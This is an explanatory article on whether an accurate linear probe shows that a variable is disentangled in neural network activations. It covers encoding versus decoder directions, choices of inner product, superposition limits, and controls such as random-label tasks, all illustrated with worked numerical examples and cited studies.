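# Does an accurate linear probe show that a variable is disentangled in neural activations?

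## What a linear probe measures and what "disentangled" adds

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a statistical model that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of the sentence "She drove her car". Machine-learning researchers fit probes to find out what information a layer holds. Neuroscientists fit the same kind of model to recordings of brain activity and call it decoding.

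A linear probe that predicts tense without error shows that tense can be read from the network's activations. It does not show that tense is "disentangled", or kept separate from everything else the network encodes about the sentence, although many researchers infer this. A probe can read a variable perfectly even when the variable's code overlaps with the codes for other variables, differs between kinds of sentence, or has no effect on the network's output. Because "disentangled" has no agreed meaning, which further test a researcher needs depends on how the claim uses the word.

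### Fitting a probe

It helps to picture each activation as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, often several thousand in a language model. The probe gives every number a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the values in the activation, and ŷ is the prediction. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b while the network stays frozen.

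There are two common ways to choose the weights. Least squares, which suits numerical variables, minimizes the sum of squared differences between ŷ and the labels. For tense, we can label past sentences −1 and future sentences +1, leaving the present aside for now. Logistic regression, which suits categories, gives each tense its own weights and so its own score, converts the three scores into probabilities, and picks the weights that make the correct labels most probable.

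With thousands of weights and only a few hundred sentences, a weighted sum can match almost any labels, random ones included. The score that counts therefore comes from held-out sentences, which played no part in the fitting. For categories it is usually accuracy, the share of held-out sentences that the probe labels correctly. For numerical labels it is usually R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

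where y is the true label and ȳ the mean label. Suppose half the held-out sentences are past and half future, so that the mean is 0 and every label lies 1 away from it. A probe that misses each label by 0.2 has an R² of 1 − 0.04, or 0.96. One that always predicts the mean gets 0, and a worse one goes negative.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, fitted logistic-regression probes for tense in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They combined the activations of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each sentence into one vector, and tested the probes on 281 sentences from a separate collection. At the best layer, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 1.0 in both models. It already exceeded 0.9 at the embedding layer, where the network has only looked up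 a vector for each token. Much of the probes' success therefore requires only the information in individual words, such as "drove" and "will", that indicate tense.

### The direction that carries a variable and the direction that reads it

The encoding direction for tense is the average difference in activations between paired sentences that differ only in tense, such as "She drove her car" and "She will drive her car". It shows how the activation changes when tense changes and everything else stays the same. The decoder direction is the probe's weight vector. The two directions generally differ because the weights must both detect tense and cancel the effects of anything else that changes the activation.

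The smallest example has two numbers. The first is tense plus sentence length, and the second is sentence length alone. Changing the tense changes only the first number, so the encoding direction is (1, 0). To recover tense, the probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the encoding direction. The weight on the second number is as large as the weight on the first, although the second number contains no information about tense.

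Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave this example for brain recordings, with a heartbeat instead of sentence length. They worried that researchers were taking large classifier weights as a sign that a brain region took part in a task, and that a surgeon might one day use those weights to decide where to cut. In another of their examples, the best possible classifier puts twice as much weight on an uninformative channel as on the informative one, because doing so raises the correlation with the true label from 0.83 to 0.92.

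Their remedy is to run the regression the other way, predicting each number in the activation from the variable. With two classes, this amounts to taking the difference between the class means, but it recovers the encoding direction only if the other variables are balanced across the classes. If the future-tense sentences in a dataset are also longer, for example, the difference between the means also includes the effect of length.

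The same gap appears in trained networks. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, fitted linear probes to activations from language models' written reasoning. Each probe predicts whether copying an activation into a run where the model must answer immediately will produce the right answer. To push the models towards right answers, they built directions from the class means rather than from the probes' weights, because the weights also cancel noise and did not point along the difference between the classes.

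In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added timestamps to some photographs of skin lesions. They compared activations for the same photograph with and without the stamp to find the true direction in which the network encodes it. At every convolutional layer of the image network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to that direction than the classifier's weights were, even though the weights separated stamped from unstamped photographs better.

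### How a good readout became evidence of representation

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method in language research to Köhn (2015) and Gupta and colleagues (2015), who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers at many layers of image networks and compared these "probes" to thermometers placed at different points. In ResNet-50, an image classification network, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer in their table.

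Each layer computes its activation from the layer before, so no layer can contain more information about the photograph than the one before it. Alain and Bengio correctly concluded that their probes measured how easily a linear classifier could use the information, rather than how much information there was.

Later work was often less careful. Networks were hard to interpret and probes took little compute. A weighted sum also seemed too simple to compute a property by itself, so a good score seemed attributable to the network. Conneau and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a successful classifier means the network is "storing readable tense information". That same year, Hupkes and colleagues went further and treated a linear probe as a guide to the features a network actually uses. Belinkov observes that this literature used words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining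 them precisely.

The linear representation hypothesis later gave this habit a theoretical basis. It holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish three forms of the hypothesis. In the strong form, all the features a network uses are linear directions, and in the weak form, some are. The causal form, which they take from Park and colleagues, has three parts: the differences between paired inputs lie in a common subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable way of measuring angles unifies the three parts. That result would do much to justify the inference from probes, but as Lee and colleagues point out,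 it covers only a network's last layer, and most probing is done on earlier layers.

The survey also gives an example of how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the choice of label. Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on the board game Othello. Their probes were between 62% and 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but reached 99% when the same pieces were labelled as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. A poor score is thus weak evidence that a variable is missing. As for good scores, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, call the usual test too permissive, because a large enough network with random weights can pass it.

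### Six things "disentangled" can mean

Tense can only be entangled with another variable, such as grammatical aspect. Aspect marks whether an event is simple ("drove"), ongoing ("was driving"), completed ("had driven") or both ongoing and completed ("had been driving"). English combines three tenses with four aspects into twelve forms. Someone who says tense is disentangled from aspect could mean any of the following.

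- The directions are linearly independent: no weighted sum of the aspect directions produces a tense direction. The angle between them may still be small.
- The subspaces are orthogonal. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions, which a variable with more than two values generally needs. Every direction in the tense subspace is at right angles to every direction in the aspect subspace.
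- The code is factored rather than joint, with one part for tense and another for aspect instead of a separate pattern for each of the twelve forms.
- Each variable has its own coordinate, so that some single number in the activation tracks tense and nothing else.
- The code is the same in every condition: going from past to future moves the activation the same way in an ongoing sentence as in a completed one.
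- Control is selective. Someone who intervenes on the activation can change the tense of what the network writes and leave the aspect and the subject matter alone.

Orthogonal subspaces are always linearly independent, but the reverse does not hold. Otherwise, one of these claims can be true without another. For instance, rotating the whole activation space destroys any match between variables and single coordinates, but does not change any angle or the accuracy of any refitted least-squares probe.

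Factored and joint codes differ in how many dimensions they need. Three tenses span a plane and four aspects span a three-dimensional space, so a factored code needs 2 + 3 = 5 dimensions. A joint code with a separate point for each of the twelve combinations needs 11. A linear probe can read tense perfectly from either code, since in the joint code it can give the same score to all four past forms. But if the twelve points are equally far apart, the step from past to future in completed sentences is at right angles to the same step in ongoing ones, so the joint code completely fails the requirement that tense be coded the same way in every condition.

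In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small language-model-style networks on sequences from five hidden processes and wanted to know whether each process had its own orthogonal subspace. They note in an appendix that low regression error does not by itself imply orthogonality, because overlapping subspaces could still allow an accurate linear readout of each process, so they measured the overlap separately.

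Klerings and colleagues also found a cosine of 0.02 between a tense direction and an aspect direction, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. This is suggestive, but they computed the directions by correcting the class means for the covariance of the activations, which makes them closer to decoder directions than to encoding directions. Nearly orthogonal decoder directions don't establish how the activation itself moves when tense or aspect changes.

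Selective control is even further from what a probe measures. When Klerings and colleagues pushed Llama towards the present tense, a sentence about the sun setting over the ocean became a present-tense sentence about a 25-year-old vegetarian. A good probe also does not necessarily supply a good direction to push along. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, with side effects held equal, the direction that predicts a concept best is not the one that changes it best.

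Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, proposed defining the term by how a representation responds to changes in the world. Their example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour, each without affecting the other two. On their definition, a representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces and each kind of change acts on exactly one of them. It is linearly disentangled if each kind of change also acts linearly on its subspace.

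The definition allows subspaces of any size and any choice of axes, so it does not require one variable per coordinate. It also depends on a list of transformations that researchers must choose, and some lists cannot work. For example, the result of rotating an object about three axes depends on the order of the rotations, so no representation can give each axis its own subspace. The right transformations are clear for position and colour but less obvious for tense, and most probing studies choose their variables because labels exist for them.

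### Decodable and used

The first five meanings describe how the activation is arranged, and none of them requires the network to use tense. Only selective control requires the output to respond when tense changes in the activation. Probing gives little support for the claim that the network uses tense, because the researcher fits the probe after training and the network never uses the probe's weights. In an experiment that Belinkov reviews, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

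Whether a variable is disentangled doesn't determine whether the network uses it. A network might rely heavily on a joint code for tense and aspect, or it might encode tense along its own orthogonal direction that no later layer uses. To show that a network uses a variable, a researcher has to change or remove the variable in the activation and see whether the output changes.

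## Why overlapping codes can be read out without error

Take two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. z₁ could be tense, with past and future labelled −1 and +1 as before, and z₂ could be sentence length, with −1 for short and +1 for long. A layer could encode the pair in any of these ways:

- SEPARATE gives each variable its own coordinate. The activation is (z₁, z₂).
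- SLANTED gives each variable its own direction, but the directions are only 30 degrees apart. The activation is z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, where a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (cos 30°, sin 30°), or about (0.87, 0.5).
- JOINT gives each of the four combinations its own coordinate, which is 1 when that combination occurs and 0 otherwise (a "one-hot" vector).

| z₁ | z₂ | SEPARATE | SLANTED | JOINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
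| +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | (1.87, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (0.13, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1) | (−0.13, 0.5) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1.87, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A linear probe recovers both variables without error from all three codes, even though SLANTED does not have orthogonal directions and JOINT is not factored. The probe weights for z₁ and z₂ are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for SEPARATE, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) for JOINT, and (1, −1.73) and (0, 2) for SLANTED. In the second row of the table, for example, the SLANTED probe for z₁ computes 0.13 + 1.73 × 0.5, which is 1. R² is 1 in all six cases, so a researcher cannot tell from R² which code the layer uses.

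### How a probe cancels the overlap

Suppose a₂ lies at an angle θ to a₁, so that a₂ = (cos θ, sin θ). A probe for z₁ needs weights w with w·a₁ = 1, so that z₁ comes through at full strength, and w·a₂ = 0, so that z₂ contributes nothing. The first condition sets the first weight to 1. The second condition then requires cos θ + w₂ sin θ = 0, which gives

w = (1, −cot θ)

A solution exists at every angle except 0 and 180 degrees, where both directions lie on one line. At 90 degrees the decoder is (1, 0), the same as the encoding direction. At 30 degrees it is (1, −1.73), which points 60 degrees away from a₁. At 45 degrees the formula gives (1, −1), the decoder in the previous section's example of tense and sentence length.

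The argument extends to any number of variables, as long as each one adds its own direction to the activation. Subtracting from a₁ the part that lies in the span of the other encoding directions leaves a remainder orthogonal to all of them. If the remainder is nonzero, a probe along it reads z₁ exactly. So an exact readout of every variable requires only that the encoding directions be linearly independent, and they can be far from orthogonal.

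Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate the same point with the features "cat" and "happy" in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They note that each feature's encoding direction must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probes, but can be at almost any angle to the other encoding directions.

They also construct an extreme case from unit vectors a*, b*, c₁, c₂, …, all nearly orthogonal to one another. Feature i gets the encoding direction cᵢ + λa* and the probe cᵢ + λb*. With λ = 3, any two encoding directions have a cosine of about 0.9, because they share a large component along a*. Any two probes also have a cosine of about 0.9, while a feature's probe and its own encoding direction have a cosine of only 0.1. The readout still works because a* and b* contribute almost nothing to the dot product of a probe with an encoding direction.

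This arrangement needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if the readout is accurate and all the encoding and probe vectors have lengths close to 1, each probe must nearly line up with its feature's encoding direction, and the encoding directions of different features must be nearly orthogonal.

### The cost of overlap is noise

A long weight vector amplifies noise. If each coordinate of the activation has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the probe's output has a variance of σ² times the squared length of w:

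σ²(1 + cot²θ) = σ²/sin²θ

Compared with orthogonal directions, the noise variance is 4 times as large at 30 degrees and 33 times as large at 10 degrees. The effect on the probe's score is much smaller when there is little noise to begin with. For σ = 0.1, the best possible linear probes for z₁ score as follows:

| Angle between a₁ and a₂ | Noise factor 1/sin²θ | R² | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
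| 90° | 1 | 0.99 | 100% |
| 30° | 4 | 0.96 | 100% |
| 10° | 33 | 0.80 | 98% |

At 10 degrees, a probe that cancelled z₂ completely would have an R² of 0.67. Least squares reaches 0.80 by using shorter weights, although these leave some of z₂ in the probe's output.

An R² of 0.96 could also come from orthogonal directions with twice as much noise. JOINT has the same R² when σ is 0.1, because z₁ moves the activation only half as far along its readout direction as in SEPARATE. Accuracy is even less informative, since it stays at 98% when the directions are only 10 degrees apart.

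An artificial network normally computes the same activation each time it receives the same input, so most of the "noise" is the effect of other properties of the input that the probe fails to cancel. Brain recordings also vary from trial to trial, so keeping variables orthogonal is more useful in a brain. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, review evidence that in monkeys' motor cortex, the signals for preparing a movement and for making it lie in orthogonal subspaces, which could stop preparation from triggering the movement. They caution that there is little direct evidence that the brain itself reads information through orthogonal linear decoders.

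### Reading one variable from a joint code

JOINT can also represent uncertainty, with each coordinate holding the probability of one combination. Suppose a network gives z₁ = +1 a probability of p = 0.8 and z₂ = +1 a probability of q = 0.3, and treats the two as independent. The activation is then

(pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q)) = (0.24, 0.56, 0.06, 0.14)

The first two entries add up to p (0.24 + 0.56 = 0.8), and the first and third add up to q (0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3). Statisticians call this marginalizing. It only requires addition, so a linear probe can do it exactly, with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) for p. Shai and colleagues give the general version, in which a single linear map takes the joint probabilities of any number of variables to the separate probabilities for each.

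The reverse step is not linear. The product pq is not a weighted sum of p and q, so a linear probe cannot recover the joint probabilities from a code that stores only p and q.

The probe for p also returns the same value whether or not the network treats the variables as independent. The activation (0.30, 0.50, 0, 0.20) again gives p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, but z₂ is never +1 when z₁ is −1. A researcher who reads out only p and q would miss this dependence.

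As p and q vary independently, the JOINT activations trace out a curved surface. In Jazayeri and Ostojic's terms, the surface has an intrinsic dimensionality of two, because two numbers locate any point on it, and an embedding dimensionality of three, because it curves and so does not fit in a plane. A probe projects the surface onto a line, and its output does not show the curvature.

The extra dimension is easier to identify from a different set of perpendicular axes. Going back to the one-hot version, use the vectors (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), each divided by 2. In these coordinates the activation is

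½ (1, z₁, z₂, z₁z₂)

JOINT is therefore SEPARATE at half the size, plus a constant and the product z₁z₂. The average effects of z₁ and z₂ are orthogonal in JOINT, so a researcher who compared only class means might mistake it for SEPARATE.

The product term, though, makes the effect of z₁ depend on z₂, as the effect of tense depended on aspect in the earlier joint code. Raising z₁ from −1 to +1 moves the activation by (1, 0, −1, 0) when z₂ is +1, but by (0, 1, 0, −1) when z₂ is −1. The product term also lets a linear probe read whether z₁ and z₂ are equal. No linear probe can do that with SEPARATE or SLANTED, where the best R² for the product is 0.

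More dimensions thus allow more readouts. Jazayeri and Ostojic note that high-dimensional codes make it easier to extract variables without interference, but can make it harder to generalize to new situations. The random networks that Kutluozen and colleagues describe can pass a probe test because they, too, have many dimensions.

### Orthogonality depends on the inner product

Multiplying a SEPARATE activation by the matrix with columns a₁ and a₂ turns it into a SLANTED one, and the inverse matrix turns it back. No invertible change of coordinates destroys a linear readout. If an invertible matrix D turns every activation h into Dh, a probe with weights w gives the same output once its weights are changed to (D⁻¹)ᵀw. Replacing the next layer's weight matrix W with WD⁻¹ likewise cancels the change. D preserves linear independence and the dimensions of subspaces, but it can change the angle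 between two directions to almost any other angle. A suitable D could put a₁ and a₂ at right angles or one degree apart.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) made such changes in trained networks. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, all the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. Each activation's nearest neighbours also changed. Of the activations that were among the ten nearest either before or after the change, an average of 72% were among them both times. In an image network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the cosines changed by only 0.05, but the neighbours changed about as much.

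Measuring angles requires an inner product, which is a rule for computing lengths and angles. The usual one is the dot product, uᵀv. The others have the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Using the dot product after applying D gives the same angles as using M = DᵀD before applying D.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked which inner product is appropriate for a language model. The model's last step scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the word. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix A, and all the context vectors by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves every score unchanged. The training objective depends only on the probabilities computed from these scores, so it does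 not single out an inner product.

Park and colleagues therefore chose an inner product based on what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal. To find one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and take M to be the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This is equivalent to "whitening" the space, or rescaling it so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction.

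The same calculation works for SLANTED, with the covariance of the activations in place of that of the word vectors. Without noise, the inverse covariance matrix is

M = [1, −1.73; −1.73, 7]

where the semicolon separates the rows. With this M, a₁ᵀMa₂ = 0, so the two directions count as orthogonal. Multiplying a₁ by M gives (1, −1.73), which is the decoder for z₁. This is the unification that Park and colleagues proved for language models: the direction that measures a concept and the direction that changes it become the same.

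Measuring the angle after whitening partly assumes what one would like to test. In SLANTED, whitening makes z₁ and z₂ orthogonal whatever their original angle was. If the variables had a correlation of 0.5 in the dataset, the cosine after whitening would be −0.5. In this example, the whitened angle depends only on the data, not on how the network arranged its directions.

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* reports a similar problem in a real model, Gemma-2B. Later work by Park's group had used whitening to show that hierarchical concepts such as "animal" and "mammal" have orthogonal components. *Intricacies* repeated the analysis with emotions and found that joy was nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. It found the same pattern in categories made of random objects and in word vectors from an untrained model.

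Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 1/√n in n dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language models, that is 0.016. Klerings and colleagues found a cosine of 0.02 between tense and aspect, which is about what two unrelated directions would give. The near-orthogonality of these directions therefore doesn't show that training pushed tense and aspect apart.

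Park and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves one free number per dimension and that they have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to 1. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a different inner product, based on activations instead of word vectors, which makes the model's elementary features orthogonal to one another. Each proposal fixes in advance what should be orthogonal, so any choice may seem arbitrary. Cain recommends that researchers either use quantities that do not depend on the coordinates or state which coordinates they have chosen.

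### Why some coordinates matter more than others

The objection is right about what a linear readout can establish, but it goes too far if it implies that all coordinates describe a trained network equally well. One reason they don't is noise. If the noise is equally large in every direction of the actual activation space, variables encoded along directions 10 degrees apart are harder to read out separately than variables encoded along orthogonal directions. Changing coordinates can make the directions orthogonal, but it also stretches the noise, so the best probe is no more accurate than before.

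Normalization also limits which coordinate changes the next layer can easily undo. Many language models use RMSNorm, which rescales the activation to a standard length before each block of computation. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) includes a proof that rotating an activation before or after dividing it by its length gives the same result. The order does matter for invertible matrices in general. If D stretches some directions more than others, it changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, and the next layer cannot simply undo this with D⁻¹. Cain avoided the problem by changing coordinates just before the final linear classifier.

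RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if these gains differ and stay in RMSNorm, even most rotations no longer work, and one can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Moving the gains into the neighbouring weights first makes rotations possible again.

If angles were arbitrary, we would have little reason to expect them to match between networks trained by different companies. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this with 23 language models from five families. For each word, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, then compared the angles between these directions across models. On a similarity scale where unrelated patterns average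 0 and matching ones score 1, models from different families scored 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after the researchers shuffled the words.

Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's and used it to steer the second model towards words left out of the fitting. The rotation was 92% as effective as the best unrestricted linear map. If the models' angles were arbitrary, mapping between them would have required stretching and shearing, which a rotation cannot do. The result is good evidence that angles in the ordinary dot product depend on more than the choice of coordinates, although it does not show that these angles are the only possible ones, because the models have similar architectures and training text. It also supports a common convention, which *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) follows,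 that measures of similarity between networks should ignore rotations and uniform scaling but not arbitrary linear maps.

The weights of later layers also matter because they stay fixed when a researcher edits an activation. If a later layer reads a variable with weights w, adding a vector δ to the activation changes the readout by w·δ. Murphy and Brostow point out that such products are the same in every coordinate system, so a researcher can predict the effect of an edit without choosing an inner product.

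Suppose the later layers read SLANTED with the exact decoders. Adding a₁ then raises the readout of z₁ by 1 and leaves that of z₂ unchanged, even at 10 degrees. Adding the probe's weights, (1, −1.73), raises the readout of z₁ by 4 but lowers that of z₂ by about 3.5. A researcher can therefore still control one variable selectively when encoding directions overlap, provided they add the variable's encoding direction and not its decoder.

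### Variables stored linearly that a probe cannot read

So far, each code has had at least as many dimensions as variables. With fewer, a probe can fail even though the network stores everything linearly. Suppose a layer has to encode z₁ and z₂ in a single number:

x = z₁ + 2z₂

x can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and each value identifies one combination, so no information is lost. But z₁ is +1 when x is −1 or 3, and −1 when x is −3 or 1, so no threshold on x separates the two cases. The best linear probe for z₁ has an R² of 0.2, and the best linear classifier is 75% accurate, whereas a lookup table with four entries would make no mistakes.

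Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. It is plausible in language models because text can involve an enormous number of concepts, but any one passage involves only a few. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that earlier work often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that linear probes can recover those values.

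Garg and colleagues then ask how many dimensions a layer needs for m features when at most k are active at a time. If the decoder can be nonlinear, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. This follows from classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of signals with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. If every readout must be linear and accurate for every combination of active features, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with k². They prove that k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor that depends on the permitted error, and that the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k).

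The square comes from interference, since each active feature leaks slightly into the probes for the others. If k leaks have the same sign, each must be smaller than about ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Random directions in d dimensions have dot products of around 1/√d, so making the dot products k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

Choosing better directions does not help much. If there are too few dimensions, some probe must respond to at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each in magnitude. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features pushes the error above ε. The limit still holds if the probe adds a constant and a standard activation function such as ReLU, or if the features can only be "on" or "off".

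*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas to estimate that, for a million concepts with 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical layer with 4,096 dimensions would fall in between. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the paper sets the unknown constants in the formulas to 1.

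The requirement is also much stricter than what most probing studies test, because it covers the worst possible combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers typical inputs instead. If the feature directions are random, the leaks have different signs and mostly cancel, so their total grows with √k instead of k. The number of dimensions then needs to grow only with k log m for all the readouts to be accurate with high probability. Interference uses up some of the margin for error, so a layer with many active features tolerates less noise.

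Under Vompa's assumptions, a probe for one of the million concepts can seem very accurate. If 100 concepts are active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the interference in each readout has a standard deviation of √(100/4096), or about 0.16. A probe that reports a concept whenever its readout exceeds 0.5 would be wrong on about 7 inputs in 10,000. A researcher who tested it on equal numbers of positive and negative examples would measure an accuracy above 99.9%. But applying a million such probes to one input would produce almost 700 false alarms alongside the 100 active concepts.

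A nonlinear method can do better because it infers the concepts together, searching for a small set that explains the whole activation. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave such a method the true feature directions, and it recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every size they tried, including in combinations absent from the training data. Learning the directions is harder. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into a few active features, learned directions that were substantially wrong. Even when the better search replaced their one-step readout, they still did worse than the method given the true directions. On the small language model Pythia-70M, however, a search with learned directions produced features that predicted labels better than the raw activations did.

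## Ruling out readouts that come from the probe or the dataset

An accurate probe is evidence about a network only if its accuracy comes from the network. The accuracy may instead come from the probe, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels, or from the dataset, because another variable can correlate with the labelled one. Researchers should check for both before measuring any angles.

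### More dimensions than examples

Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 sentences by tossing a coin for each one. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit these meaningless labels perfectly. This follows from a result that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take p points in n dimensions, and assume that every set of n or fewer points is linearly independent, a condition called general position. There are 2ᵖ ways to sort the points into two classes. The number of sortings that a flat boundary through the origin can achieve is

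C(p, n) = 2 Σ (p − 1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to n − 1

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one point at a time. If some boundary that achieves a sorting also passes through the new point, tilting it slightly puts that point in either class, so one sorting becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, n − 1) of the sortings double, and

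C(p + 1, n) = C(p, n) + C(p, n − 1)

A probe's constant works like one extra dimension, because the boundary no longer has to pass through the origin. The four activations of SEPARATE lie in two dimensions, so n is 3 and, by the formula, a linear probe can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two labellings depend on whether z₁ and z₂ are equal, which no linear probe can read from SEPARATE. For JOINT, a linear probe can fit all 16.

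Dividing C(p, n) by 2ᵖ gives the probability of getting fewer than n heads in p − 1 coin tosses. With 4,096 dimensions and a constant, the share of labellings that a probe can fit stays near 100% for a long time and then collapses:

| Examples | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |

Real activations often span fewer dimensions than the layer has. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that Cover's count still holds for points in a smaller subspace, using the dimension of that subspace. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the count to data made of several pieces, some of them curved. The halfway point is then twice the number of dimensions spanned by the piece that spans the fewest. If sentences built from one template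 produce activations that span only 50 dimensions, a probe can't fit most random labellings of much more than 100 sentences.

With fewer examples than dimensions, then, perfect accuracy on the training data is no evidence that the activations encode the variable. On 100 held-out sentences, a probe trained on coin-toss labels averages 50% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Reporting the best of 32 layers could therefore give about 60% on random labels, if the layers' scores were independent. It is safer to choose the layer on one held-out set and report its score on another.

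Regularization helps when many weight vectors fit the training data equally well, because most of them will do badly on new sentences. Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, which favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. But the penalty can also make the probe miss a variable. If the two directions in SLANTED were 10 degrees apart, cancelling z₂ would take a weight vector 5.8 times as long as in SEPARATE, and a strong penalty would prevent that.

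### Random labels for words

Held-out sentences share many words with the training sentences, so a probe can do well by memorizing a label for each word, without using anything else the network has computed about the sentence.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. They also built a "control task", in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Drove" might always count as an adjective, for example. A probe can succeed at the control task only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

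| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear and nonlinear probes score almost the same on the real task, but the larger nonlinear probe could learn nearly any tagging of the vocabulary. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right. Cover's count suggests why, since a few common words make up much of any text and a probe with many dimensions can learn a separate tag for each.

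Dropout, then the usual way to constrain probes, did little to make the nonlinear ones more selective. The ranking of layers also depended on whether probes were compared by accuracy or selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity was easier to read from the first layer.

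Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the control task is too unlike language. It gives "love" a single tag, though the word can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal solution to the task is a lookup table. They also saw no reason to penalize memorization, since it is part of knowing a language. They argued that if the aim is to estimate how much information an activation contains, one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

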